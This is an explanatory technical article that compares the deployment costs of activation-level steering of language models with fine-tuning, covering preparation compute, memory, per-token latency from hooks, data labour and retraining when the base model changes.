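# What it costs to deploy activation-level control of a language model, compared with fine-tuning it once

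## What is being compared and which costs count

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Organisations that deploy one often want to change its behaviour a little, for example to give it a warmer tone, reduce harmful answers or make it more willing to admit uncertainty. They can do this in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training and changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers that stay the same from one request to the next. Activation editing leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while generating an answer.

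Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before the model is deployed. An activation edit may need far less preparation, but the serving system has to apply it on every request, usually at every token, for as long as the model stays in use. Which one is cheaper depends on how much text the model will process and on some details of how inference hardware uses its time.

### How a transformer produces a token

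Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to a token's vector. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of the preceding tokens and adds the result. A feed-forward block, which handles each token separately, then adds something of its own. Leaving out normalisation, a vector x goes through a layer like this:

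x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x_out = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system samples the next token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In LLaMA 2-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights and 40 layers, each hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers.

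An activation edit is any change to these vectors during generation. The simplest kind adds a steering vector, a fixed direction v, at a chosen layer with a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes one way to find v, which is to average the hidden states over sentences in the wanted style and contrast that average with the one for other styles. Engineers usually apply the vector through a hook, which is code attached to a layer that can read or overwrite the layer's output. Every layer above the hook computes from the edited state, and later tokens attend to what those layers produce, so one small addition can shift the rest of the answer.

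Fine-tuning acts on the matrices inside the blocks. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much smaller change, which freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and r = 8, the correction has 81,920 trainable numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

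This pair of matrices, called a LoRA adapter, can run in two forms. In the merged form, the operator computes W₀ + BA once and stores the sum, so the served model has the same shape as the original and takes the same time per token. In the unmerged form, the adapter stays separate and the server computes W₀x + BAx at every step. This takes some extra computation, but it lets one copy of the base model serve requests that need different adapters, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is awkward after merging. The option matters because adapters take so few resources to make that people have created hundreds of thousands of them, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on serving many adapters together.

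### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

To generate a new token, a transformer's attention blocks need only two vectors from each earlier token at each layer, a key and a value. These do not change once the model has computed them, so servers store them in a KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, and long answers would be impractically slow.

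Inference with a key-value cache has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each step reads the cache and adds an entry to it. Many servers also use prefix caching. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the server keeps that part of the cache and skips the repeated prefill. An activation edit during prefill changes the cache, because the keys and values in the layers above the edit are computed from edited states.

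Prefill and decode use the hardware differently. An accelerator holds the weights in high-bandwidth memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before multiplying by them. The moving and the multiplying overlap, so the slower of the two sets the time. An operation is usually called compute-bound if the multiplying is slower and memory-bound if the moving is slower (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026).

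*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates when memory traffic, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed of a single matrix multiplication. Multiplying B token vectors of length D by a D × F weight matrix takes 2BDF arithmetic operations. With 16-bit numbers, the matrix occupies 2DF bytes and accounts for nearly all the memory traffic when B is modest, so there are about B operations per byte moved. Google's TPU v5e chip can perform 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and move 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, or 240 operations per byte. If fewer than 240 tokens are processed together, loading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

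A prompt of a few hundred tokens exceeds that threshold on its own, so prefill is normally compute-bound. Decode processes one token per request at each step, so a single user keeps such a chip's arithmetic units busy for roughly 1/240 of the time. The chip spends the rest of the time fetching weights.

The standard remedy is to share the fetch. With continuous batching, a server pushes the current token of many requests through the model in one forward pass, and requests join and leave the batch at each step. Sharing works for the weights. It does nothing for attention, because every request has its own KV cache and the chip must read all of them. For small batches this gives a lower bound on the time for one decode step:

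step time ≥ (batch size × KV cache per request + size of weights) / memory bandwidth

The weights of LLaMA 2-13B take 26 GB, and the cache for one 8,192-token sequence takes another 6.7 GB. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that, on eight TPU v5e chips, the theoretical minimum time to generate one token per request is 4.98 milliseconds for one request and 12.13 milliseconds for a batch of eight. Each user waits longer with the larger batch, but total output rises from about 201 to 659 tokens per second. Better chips are unlikely to remove the memory bottleneck soon. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

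An activation edit requires little arithmetic, so at small batch sizes it adds almost no time if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. In one test on Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that fixed steering changed the time per token by no more than measurement noise.

But latency doesn't depend only on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time of a forward pass into arithmetic, memory traffic, network traffic and fixed latency, which is the time an operation takes to start, however small it is. An add-on that does little computation can still be slow if it inserts operations that must finish before the rest of the model can run. Hu and colleagues measured this with adapter layers, an older fine-tuning method that places small extra layers in sequence between the existing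 ones. On GPT-2 medium, with one sequence of 128 tokens, two designs with 11 million added weights lengthened a forward pass by 20.7% and 30.3%. With 16 sequences of 256 tokens, the increases fell to 5.0% and 8.4%. So a count of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to a method's effect on latency, and a percentage measured at one batch size may not hold at another.

### The edit as a control signal

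Control theory represents a system by a state s_t and a rule for the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, ω_t), where ω_t is chance and u_t is a signal that the controller chooses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model in these terms. Each time step is one token, the state consists of the KV cache and the final-layer hidden state, and sampling supplies the chance. An ordinary model has no u_t. An activation edit adds one to the state, while fine-tuning changes f. A steering vector is a signal chosen in advance. RE-Control, the method introduced in that paper, searches for a new signal at every token, using a value function, which is a small network that predicts the finished answer's reward from the current state. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular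 steering methods correspond to proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to an error signal. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adjusts the edit layer by layer according to how far a feature is from its target, but keeps the feedback coefficients fixed, which leaves little to compute during generation. A controller can therefore react to the state with little added computation, depending on what it has to calculate before the next token is released.

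### Where the costs fall

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) splits the cost of activation steering into three phases: one-time training, setup for each new concept, and overhead per token during generation. Overhead here means the extra serving cost as a fraction of the unmodified model's. The same phases apply to fine-tuning. A merged LoRA adapter needs a new training run for each new objective but then adds no overhead. RE-Control trains only a small value function, but it adds computation to every token. Its developers, Kong and colleagues, acknowledge that users who care most about real-time speed are better off with a method that does the extra computation during training.

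Figures from Jin and colleagues for Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, show that three steering methods spread their costs differently. DiffMean is a plain steering vector, the difference between two averages. HyperSteer trains a second large network that turns a written description of a concept into a steering vector. FLAS, Jin and colleagues' own method, trains one extra transformer-style block that moves each hidden state towards the described concept in three small steps. They timed all three on a single A100 GPU, with one request at a time.

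| Method | One-time training | Setup for a new concept | Prefill time | Time per generated token | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | none | collect contrasting examples | about 1.00× | about 1.00× | 0.178 |
| HyperSteer | network of 2.62 billion weights | one pass through that network | 3.54× | about 1.00× | 0.742 |
| FLAS | block of 97.6 million weights | one pass through two layers | 1.57× | 1.52× | 1.025 |

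FLAS adds 20 milliseconds to prefill and HyperSteer adds 89, but FLAS then takes 17 milliseconds longer than HyperSteer on each generated token, so its advantage is gone by the fifth token. Over a 128-token answer, these timings add up to an overhead of about 4% for HyperSteer and 52% for FLAS. These figures exclude training, and HyperSteer requires training a network about as large as the model it steers.

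These ratios deserve some caution because most of the baseline was probably software and start-up latency, which a production server would reduce. The unmodified model took 34.1 milliseconds per token. Ma and Patterson list the A100 with five memory stacks of 461 GB per second each, so reading about 5 GB of 16-bit weights should take only two to three milliseconds. Jin and colleagues also say that they have not optimised FLAS for speed. They expect its overhead on this model to fall to 25–30%, but they have not measured this.

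Access is a further cost that latency measurements don't capture. Editing hidden states requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's internals, which a company renting a model through a text-only interface does not have. Fine-tuning requires access either to the weights or to a provider who will run the training. A customer with none of these cannot use even a method that adds no overhead.

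The other is failure to produce the behaviour. The last column of the table comes from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades whether each answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one very low grade pulls it down sharply. DiffMean takes almost no extra compute to run but scores 0.178, while asking for the concept in a prompt scores 0.731. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter scores 0.641, also below the prompt. Jin and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers, and their own method ranks first, so the exact ranking needs independent confirmation. The gap between DiffMean and the methods that work is too wide for that to matter much. A failed answer uses as much hardware time as a good one. If an edit works half the time, and the operator can spot the failures and try again,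 each usable answer takes on average twice the time given in the latency figures. If the operator cannot spot them, the failures reach users.

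## Costs before the first query

Preparation takes compute, data and people's time. Compute is the easiest to estimate, because it depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes and whether it is also trained on them.

Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. For every weight matrix, the backward pass performs two more products of the same size. One gives the change for the matrix itself, and the other carries the error signal down to the layer below. That adds four operations per weight to the original two:

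training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 5 million tokens. The rule gives 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take ten minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak of NVIDIA's H100. The rule leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which is small for short texts. This ten-minute figure is a useful baseline for activation edits, since some take far less time to prepare and others far more.

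### Steering vectors from contrast pairs

The cheapest edit needs no training. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, give the usual recipe. For each question q in a dataset D, the operator supplies a preferred answer r₊ and an undesired answer r₋. The model reads both texts, and the operator records its hidden state h at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens. The steering vector is the mean difference:

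v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(q, r₊) − h(q, r₋)]

Five hundred pairs of texts, at 200 tokens per text, come to 200,000 tokens. An 8-billion-weight model needs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations to process them, which takes eight seconds at the rate above. The pass can stop early, at the layer where the vector will go. If the hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the vector takes up 8 kilobytes.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which starts from similar pairs but edits at most 100 individual numbers instead of whole vectors. For each number, AUSteer computes the fraction of pairs in which the value is higher for the good answer than for the bad one, and the fraction in which it is lower. The larger fraction is that number's score. AUSteer selects the k numbers with the highest scores and scales each in proportion to its score and to a global strength α. All of this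 takes only forward passes and some counting.

The operator still has to choose k and α, which Feng and colleagues do with a sweep for each task. The model must answer a set of validation questions for every combination, so the search can easily take more compute than finding the edit. For illustration, testing ten values of each setting on 500 questions, with answers of 128 tokens, would require the model to generate 6.4 million tokens, using about 10¹⁷ operations. That is 32 times the compute needed to read the contrast pairs, and generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than reading it. A coarser search would take less compute, and Feng and colleagues give advice for operators with few resources.

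### Edits that require training

Weng and colleagues timed the training of four more elaborate edits on Llama 3-8B:

| Method | What the operator trains | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | a rule for when to apply a given steering vector | 70 s |
| FineSteer | a small network that combines and corrects prepared vectors | 113 s |
| TruthFlow | a network that produces a vector for each query | 156 s |
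| BiPO | one fixed steering vector | 8,951 s |

BiPO trains the fewest parameters but takes two and a half hours, about fifteen times the ten-minute yardstick. It trains a vector based on its effect on the probabilities of whole answers, so each training step has to run the language model forwards and then carry the error signal back through the frozen layers to the vector. FineSteer collects hidden states first, then fits its small network to the differences between them without running the language model. An edit's training time depends on how often the large model has to run, which is hard to predict from the number of trained parameters.

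Small differences in these timings mean little, since Weng and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors. AlphaSteer's 70 seconds also exclude the time needed to obtain the steering vector, which the method requires as an input. The three fast methods used between 16.2 and 27.5 GB of memory, well within the capacity of a single data-centre GPU.

AlphaSteer trains quickly, but it also needs 12,000 general queries to learn when not to steer the model. When Weng and colleagues retrained it with 2,000, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unedited model scored 97%, and AlphaSteer with its full data scored 95%. FineSteer reached 94% with 2,000 queries.

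An operator who wants many behaviours can train one module for all of them. FLAS, Jin and colleagues' method for turning a written concept into an edit, is trained on 16,000 concepts. It needs examples of the wanted behaviour but no contrasting bad answers. Training also covers a range of strengths, and Jin and colleagues could then use a single strength for every concept, whereas earlier methods need a separate search for each. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, FLAS scored almost as well on concepts outside its training data (1.015) as on those in it (1.025).

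This generality requires training on many concepts. Jin and colleagues trained the module repeatedly, on 9 to 16,000 concepts, and it began to outperform plain prompting on new concepts somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Collecting thousands of concepts would not be worthwhile for a single tone of voice, but a platform whose customers each want a different style could spread the expense over all of them.

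### RE-Control's value function

Before RE-Control can compute edits, the operator must train a value function, which requires running two large models over a large dataset. The base model answers the training prompts, and a separate reward model scores each finished answer. The operator stores the base model's hidden states as it generates the answers, then trains the value function on these states and scores.

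Kong and colleagues did this with SHP, a dataset of questions from Reddit in which each question comes with two comments and a record of which one users found more helpful. They used 349,000 training samples, one generated answer per prompt and a reward model with 13 billion weights. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, point to this collection as a drawback of the method, because it takes both storage and training time. The storage is easy to work out. Kong and colleagues kept only the last layer, capped answers at 128 tokens and used models with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In 16-bit format this gives:

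349,000 answers × 128 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 366 GB

The figure assumes that every answer reaches the cap and that each sample has its own prompt. Shorter answers, or several samples about the same Reddit post, would reduce it. For comparison, Kong and colleagues also fitted a fixed steering vector to predicted rewards, using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. At one per sample, these states take up 2.9 GB in total.

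Storing the states is still sensible because training the value function takes 100 passes over the data. Without the stored copy, the language model would have to process every prompt and answer again on each pass.

Kanai and colleagues avoid this preparation with a method called AISP. It adds random noise to the final hidden states, generates a batch of answers, scores them and shifts the average of the noise towards the noise that produced high scores. After several rounds, it returns the best answer found. AISP needs no training set or value function, but it still needs the reward model. It also moves computation from preparation to serving, because each query requires generating many complete answers.

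### Compute and memory for fine-tuning

The ten-minute estimate for fine-tuning does not account for memory. Training with Adam, the standard optimiser, usually takes about 16 bytes per weight. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages take four bytes each. A model with 8 billion weights therefore takes 128 GB, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. That is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, so full fine-tuning would have to spread the same ten GPU-minutes of arithmetic over several GPUs.

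LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning because only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. The frozen base model takes 16 GB, and an adapter with 10 million weights adds about 160 MB, including its gradients and running averages.

The saving in compute is smaller. The backward pass must still carry the error signal through the frozen matrices, but it no longer computes updates for them. This cuts the operations per weight per token from six to slightly more than four, and the ten-minute job to about seven minutes. BiPO has the same problem in a more extreme form, because it freezes nearly everything but still has to run the large model.

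The training objective matters as well. Supervised fine-tuning learns from one good answer per prompt. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. DPO uses two answers per prompt, and the reference model has to process both as well. With LoRA, DPO takes about six operations per weight per token instead of four, over roughly twice as many tokens, so it uses about three times as much compute per prompt as supervised training.

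Kong and colleagues describe DPO as memory-intensive because it has to manage two models at once. LoRA mostly avoids this problem. Switching the adapter off turns the model being trained back into the reference model, so one copy of the large weights can serve as both.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning method developers have traditionally used with human feedback. In each cycle, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them and the optimiser updates the weights. A typical setup also keeps a reference model and a network that estimates expected reward. Kong and colleagues allowed their PPO baseline up to 10,000 updates with batches of 16 answers, or 160,000 answers in all. RE-Control samples about as many for the same dataset, but it can generate them all from one fixed model, in batches as large as memory allows, whereas PPO has to finish each update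 before sampling the next batch.

Kong and colleagues present RE-Control as needing significantly fewer resources than fine-tuning. A rough count for their experiments on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons between more and less helpful or harmless answers, puts the difference in compute at a little over a factor of two:

| Preparation | Operations |
|---|---|
| RE-Control: sample the answers | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ |
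| RE-Control: score the answers | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| RE-Control: train the value function for 100 passes | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| RE-Control: total | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| DPO with LoRA: 10,000 steps of 16 pairs | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The count uses the number of answers, value function size and training length reported by Kong and colleagues. It assumes 200-token prompts, 128-token answers, 7 billion weights in both the base model and the reward model, and a value function trained on every stored state in each pass. At 400 trillion operations per second, RE-Control's preparation would take about 80 minutes and the DPO run about three hours. The times would probably be closer in practice, because sampling rarely reaches that speed.

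RE-Control has a clearer advantage in memory. It never backpropagates through the language model, so it can be prepared on any machine that can run the base model and the reward model, even if only one at a time.

Dataset size affects compute more than the choice between the two methods does. The DPO run in the table takes about 27 times as much compute as the seven-minute LoRA job, mostly because it processes 21 times as many tokens. Training RE-Control's value function takes more operations than the LoRA job, even though the value function has only about 34 million weights.

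### Data, search and testing

For jobs of this size, labour can easily cost more than the GPU. If a training example averages 500 tokens, a 5-million-token dataset contains 10,000 examples. Writing them by hand at five minutes each would take 833 hours, while the training run takes ten minutes. Writing 500 contrast pairs, or 1,000 texts, would take 83 hours at the same rate. Kong and colleagues avoided this expense by using public datasets, but an operator with an unusual requirement may not find a suitable one. If a language model drafts the examples, people only need to check them.

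One of the main attractions of steering vectors is that they need little data. This is an advantage over fine-tuning only if a vector achieves more with a small dataset than fine-tuning would. An operator could also use the 500 contrast pairs that built the vector for a DPO run, which would take about a minute of GPU time.

An operator may have to repeat training if the reward model turns out to be unreliable. While their paper was under review, Kong and colleagues used a public reward model that later proved unreliable for the SHP experiments, and they had to switch to another. With RE-Control, the operator can keep the sampled answers and their hidden states, but has to score every answer again and retrain the value function. With PPO, the bad scores would already have affected the weights and therefore every later answer, so the whole run would have to start over.

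Searching for good settings is usually simpler with an activation edit than with fine-tuning. An operator can change the strength of a steering vector without preparing the vector again, so each trial requires only an evaluation. Trying a new learning rate requires both another training run and an evaluation. Still, twenty LoRA runs of seven minutes each would take less than two and a half hours of training.

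RE-Control has two settings to search, the size of each step towards a higher predicted reward and the number of steps per token. Kong and colleagues chose them on 1,000 held-out prompts. The best values varied widely:

| Model and dataset | Step size | Steps per token |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.5 | 30 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.2 | 200 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 1.0 | 50 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.0 | 30 |

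An operator can't assume that settings chosen for one model or task will suit another, and choosing the setting that earns the most reward isn't safe either. As Kong and colleagues increased the number of steps, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while the coherence and diversity of the text could drop almost to zero. They therefore selected settings by the sum of reward, coherence and diversity.

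Testing has to cover abilities that the operator never meant to change. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, BiPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resist 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers), and no other method they tested on that model did better. But the model's accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K fell from 87% to 16%, and on MATH, which has harder problems, it fell from 51% to 3%. An operator who tested only for jailbreaks would have missed this damage. Fine-tuning can also erase abilities, so it needs the same kind of regression test, which checks that whatever worked before still works.

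Some of these tests need a judge as well as a GPU. Kong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Feng and colleagues employed three human annotators for open-ended writing. An operator pays for judging again with every serious candidate, whether it is an edit or a fine-tuned model. Because both methods share this expense, an hour of GPU time saved by one of them matters less as the expense grows.

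### When the base model changes

A new base model normally needs a new steering vector or adapter. The hidden states have 4,096 numbers in LLaMA2-7B and 3,584 in Gemma2-9B, so a vector made for one cannot be added to the other. Qwen3-8B also uses 4,096, but there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent a behaviour along the same direction. A LoRA adapter is a correction to particular weight matrices, so it isn't a meaningful correction to different ones.

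The prompts, contrast pairs, human preferences and test suite remain usable. How much work is left depends on how much of the other material came from the old model:

| Method | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | read the contrast pairs, choose the layer and strength, test |
| Supervised fine-tuning or DPO | train on the same data, check the training settings, test |
| PPO | sample, score and update from the beginning, test |
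| RE-Control | sample and score answers, store hidden states, train the value function, choose the settings, test |

RE-Control loses more than DPO here because its value function predicts the scores that the base model's own answers will get. The operator could save some time by running the new model on the old answers, which is faster than generating new ones. But the value function would then learn to predict the scores of text that the new model might never have generated, which could make RE-Control's edits worse.

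An operator who replaces the base model can reuse a DPO dataset, since people or other models may have written its answers. The switch requires one more training run and another round of tests. Recomputing a steering vector takes only seconds of forward passes, and nearly all of the expense is in finding the right strength again and checking that nothing else has broken.

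## The per-token cost of a fixed edit

A fixed edit makes the same change to every hidden state it is applied to. The operator chooses the vector, layer and strength in advance, so the server only has to apply the change during generation. The arithmetic takes almost no time, but measured delays range from zero to 25% because the software that applies the edit can take far longer than the arithmetic. An operator can avoid the delay by writing the edit into the model's weights, but this is possible only for some edits.

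### Counting the operations

The usual fixed edit replaces a hidden state h with h + αv. Neither α nor v changes during generation, so the operator can compute αv once and store it, and the server only has to add it to h each time it applies the edit.

In Llama-3.3-70B, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so an edit at one layer takes 8,192 additions per token. The forward pass takes about two operations for each of the 70 billion weights, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token. The edit adds one operation for every 17 million the model already performs. The ratio is the same during prefill, since a longer prompt increases both counts proportionally.

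Other fixed edits take more arithmetic. An operator might remove a direction r of length 1 from the hidden state, or multiply the whole state by a fixed matrix M:

| Edit at one layer | Formula | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | 8,192 | 0.000006% |
| Remove a direction | h − (r·h)r | about 33,000 | 0.00002% |
| Multiply by a matrix | Mh | 134 million | 0.1% |

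Memory traffic usually limits decode, so the number of bytes matters more than the number of operations. With 16-bit numbers, the server reads the vector and the hidden state and writes the new hidden state, moving 49 kilobytes in total. An H100 can move about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so this takes 15 nanoseconds. Reading the model's 141 GB of weights at the same speed takes 42 milliseconds.

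### Timings for one request at a time

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports measured per-token times for this model on 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The prompts ran one at a time on four H100 GPUs, and the model generated up to 2,048 tokens for each. The unedited model took 60.88 milliseconds per token. With a fixed vector at layer 26, it took 60.62 milliseconds.

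Extra work can't make the model faster, so the difference must be noise. The researchers also timed two edits that check each hidden state to determine whether to change it, which took 60.84 and 61.29 milliseconds. The four results span 0.67 milliseconds, about 1% of the total, and their order doesn't follow the amount of computation. An edit could still add a few tenths of a millisecond without the slowdown being distinguishable from noise.

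Peak memory rose by 0.3 GB, from 141.7 to 142.0. The researchers attribute the increase to the steering vector and some stored statistics. But the vector takes only 16 kilobytes, so most of the increase probably came from temporary buffers or other data that a production server wouldn't need.

Jin and colleagues timed three kinds of fixed vector on two smaller models, using one A100 and averaging ten runs. The vectors came from DiffMean, HyperSteer and a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks hidden states into separate features. While the model generates its answer, all three methods work the same way, by adding a finished vector at one layer.

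| Source of the vector | Gemma-2-2B-IT, ms per token | Gemma-2-9B-IT, ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| DiffMean | 34.5 | 57.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 34.0 | 57.5 |
| HyperSteer | 34.8 | 57.9 |

The three methods do identical work here, so the differences of up to 0.9 milliseconds between them show how noisy the measurements are. The edited runs were on average 0.3 milliseconds slower than the unedited ones, which could be a small real slowdown or just noise.

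Reading the smaller model's weights takes only two to three of the 34.1 milliseconds. If the 0.3-millisecond delay is real and stayed fixed on a server fast enough to cut the rest of the time to that level, the overhead would grow from about 1% to at least 10%. A test on slow research code can therefore understate the relative overhead of a fixed delay in production.

Jin and colleagues also give DiffMean's prefill slowdown as about 1.00×, but their timings for the larger model are 57.0 milliseconds without the edit and 59.8 with it, a 5% increase. This hardly affects the user, because prefill happens once per answer. A 128-token answer takes more than seven seconds, so the extra 2.8 milliseconds adds 0.04%.

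### What the hook costs

The time a fixed edit takes is mostly spent launching it on the GPU. Researchers usually run these models in PyTorch, a Python library. Python code on the CPU works through the layers and queues operations for the GPU. When it reaches a layer with a hook, it calls the hook's function, which queues the addition. Calling the function and launching the addition typically take several microseconds, hundreds of times longer than the 15 nanoseconds of data movement.

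The hook delays a token only if the GPU runs out of queued work while the CPU is handling the hook. In the Llama test, the layers were spread over four GPUs, and each token had to pass through them one after another. Reading weights therefore took at least 42 of the 61 milliseconds, which gave the CPU plenty of time to queue work before the GPU needed it.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger delay in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. They tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. On one B200 GPU, the unedited model took 127.12 milliseconds per call. Adding a fixed vector raised this to 158.58 milliseconds, a 25% increase.

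COAST multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix that keeps the directions associated with successful attempts and weakens those associated with failures. Each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so this takes about two million operations, compared with 1,024 for adding the simple vector. Even so, COAST took 157.97 milliseconds, slightly less than the addition did. Miao and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from registering and dispatching the hook, and that it affects every method that uses one.

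They are surely right that arithmetic isn't the cause, since an edit with two thousand times as many operations took no longer. They also report that COAST's computation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per step on an A100. Each call to the robot model runs ten steps, so the computation accounts for at most one of the 31 extra milliseconds.

A hook may not always add this much delay. It runs once per step and adds about 3 milliseconds each time, which is hundreds of times longer than a function call and a kernel launch normally take. The Llama test also used PyTorch hooks, and an extra 3 milliseconds per token would have been obvious there.

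More likely, the hook disabled an optimisation. Compilers can merge many small GPU operations into a few larger ones, or record a whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it without waiting for Python. A Python function in the sequence can force the software to break it up or fall back to slower code. Timing the model with an empty hook, and again with the addition built into the layer's own code, would settle the question. If this explanation is right, the 25% overhead comes from how the researchers attached the edit, and an engineer could remove most of it.

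COAST increased latency by 24% compared with no edit, which is the figure an operator needs when choosing between an edit and a fine-tuned model. Miao and colleagues describe its latency as minimal and in line with existing steering methods. The three methods they timed were within 1.2 milliseconds of each other, which supports the second claim, but that comparison leaves out any delay the methods share.

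### Steering through a sparse autoencoder

Some methods use much more computation to make an edit that turns out to be fixed. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns a hidden state into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder that turns the list back into a hidden state. Researchers use it because individual features often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as sport or positive sentiment.

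Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, apply this to diffusion language models. These models don't write from left to right. They begin with a corrupted or hidden text and refine all of it over hundreds of steps. At every step, the method encodes the hidden state x, changes the selected features and decodes the result. If x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction before the change and x̃ the one after it, the new hidden state is:

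x′ = x − x̂ + x̃

Subtracting x̂ and adding x̃ keeps whatever information the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

For a model with 8 billion weights, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of 16,000 features, encoding and decoding take about 2.6 × 10⁸ operations for each position and edited layer. This is around 1.6% of the operations in the forward pass, and 64,000 times as many as adding a vector takes. Decoding can take fewer operations if the software skips features whose value is zero, but encoding still has to compute every feature.

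Most of this work is unnecessary when the method steers a single attribute. The decoder is a matrix W plus a constant. If the method adds αδ to the selected features, the constant and all the unchanged features cancel, which leaves:

x′ − x = W(αδ)

Zhou and colleagues derive this equation to show that the edit acts only through the selected features. The equation also implies that the change doesn't depend on x, so an operator could compute Wδ once, store it as an ordinary steering vector and leave the autoencoder out of the server. Jin and colleagues timed their sparse-autoencoder vector and found no measurable delay per token.

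The shortcut doesn't work for every version of the method. When Zhou and colleagues steer several attributes at once, they set any feature value that falls below zero to zero, so the server has to compute the current values. It also has to do this for clamping, which sets a feature to a chosen value whatever it was before. In many autoencoders, though, the server can compute one feature's value with a single dot product, so clamping a few features doesn't require running the whole encoder.

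Zhou and colleagues also vary the strength over time. In MDLM, a small diffusion model, 71% of the growth in topic features occurs in the first of eight blocks of steps, so they steer strongly at the start and hardly at all later. For one attribute, the edit is still a stored vector with a strength that depends on the step number. The server could skip the edit once the strength is close to zero.

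### Adding a vector is changing a bias

A fixed vector doesn't need a hook at all if the operator can store it in the model. In a transformer layer, the feed-forward block ends by multiplying an intermediate vector a by a matrix W. It may then add a bias b, which is a list of stored numbers that stays the same for every token. The layer's output is:

x_out = x_mid + Wa + b

Adding a steering vector after the layer gives:

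x_out + αv = x_mid + Wa + (b + αv)

The operator can therefore replace b with b + αv and remove the hook. The model then produces the same hidden states as it did with the hook, apart from rounding. If the unedited model already had a bias there, the edit adds no operations.

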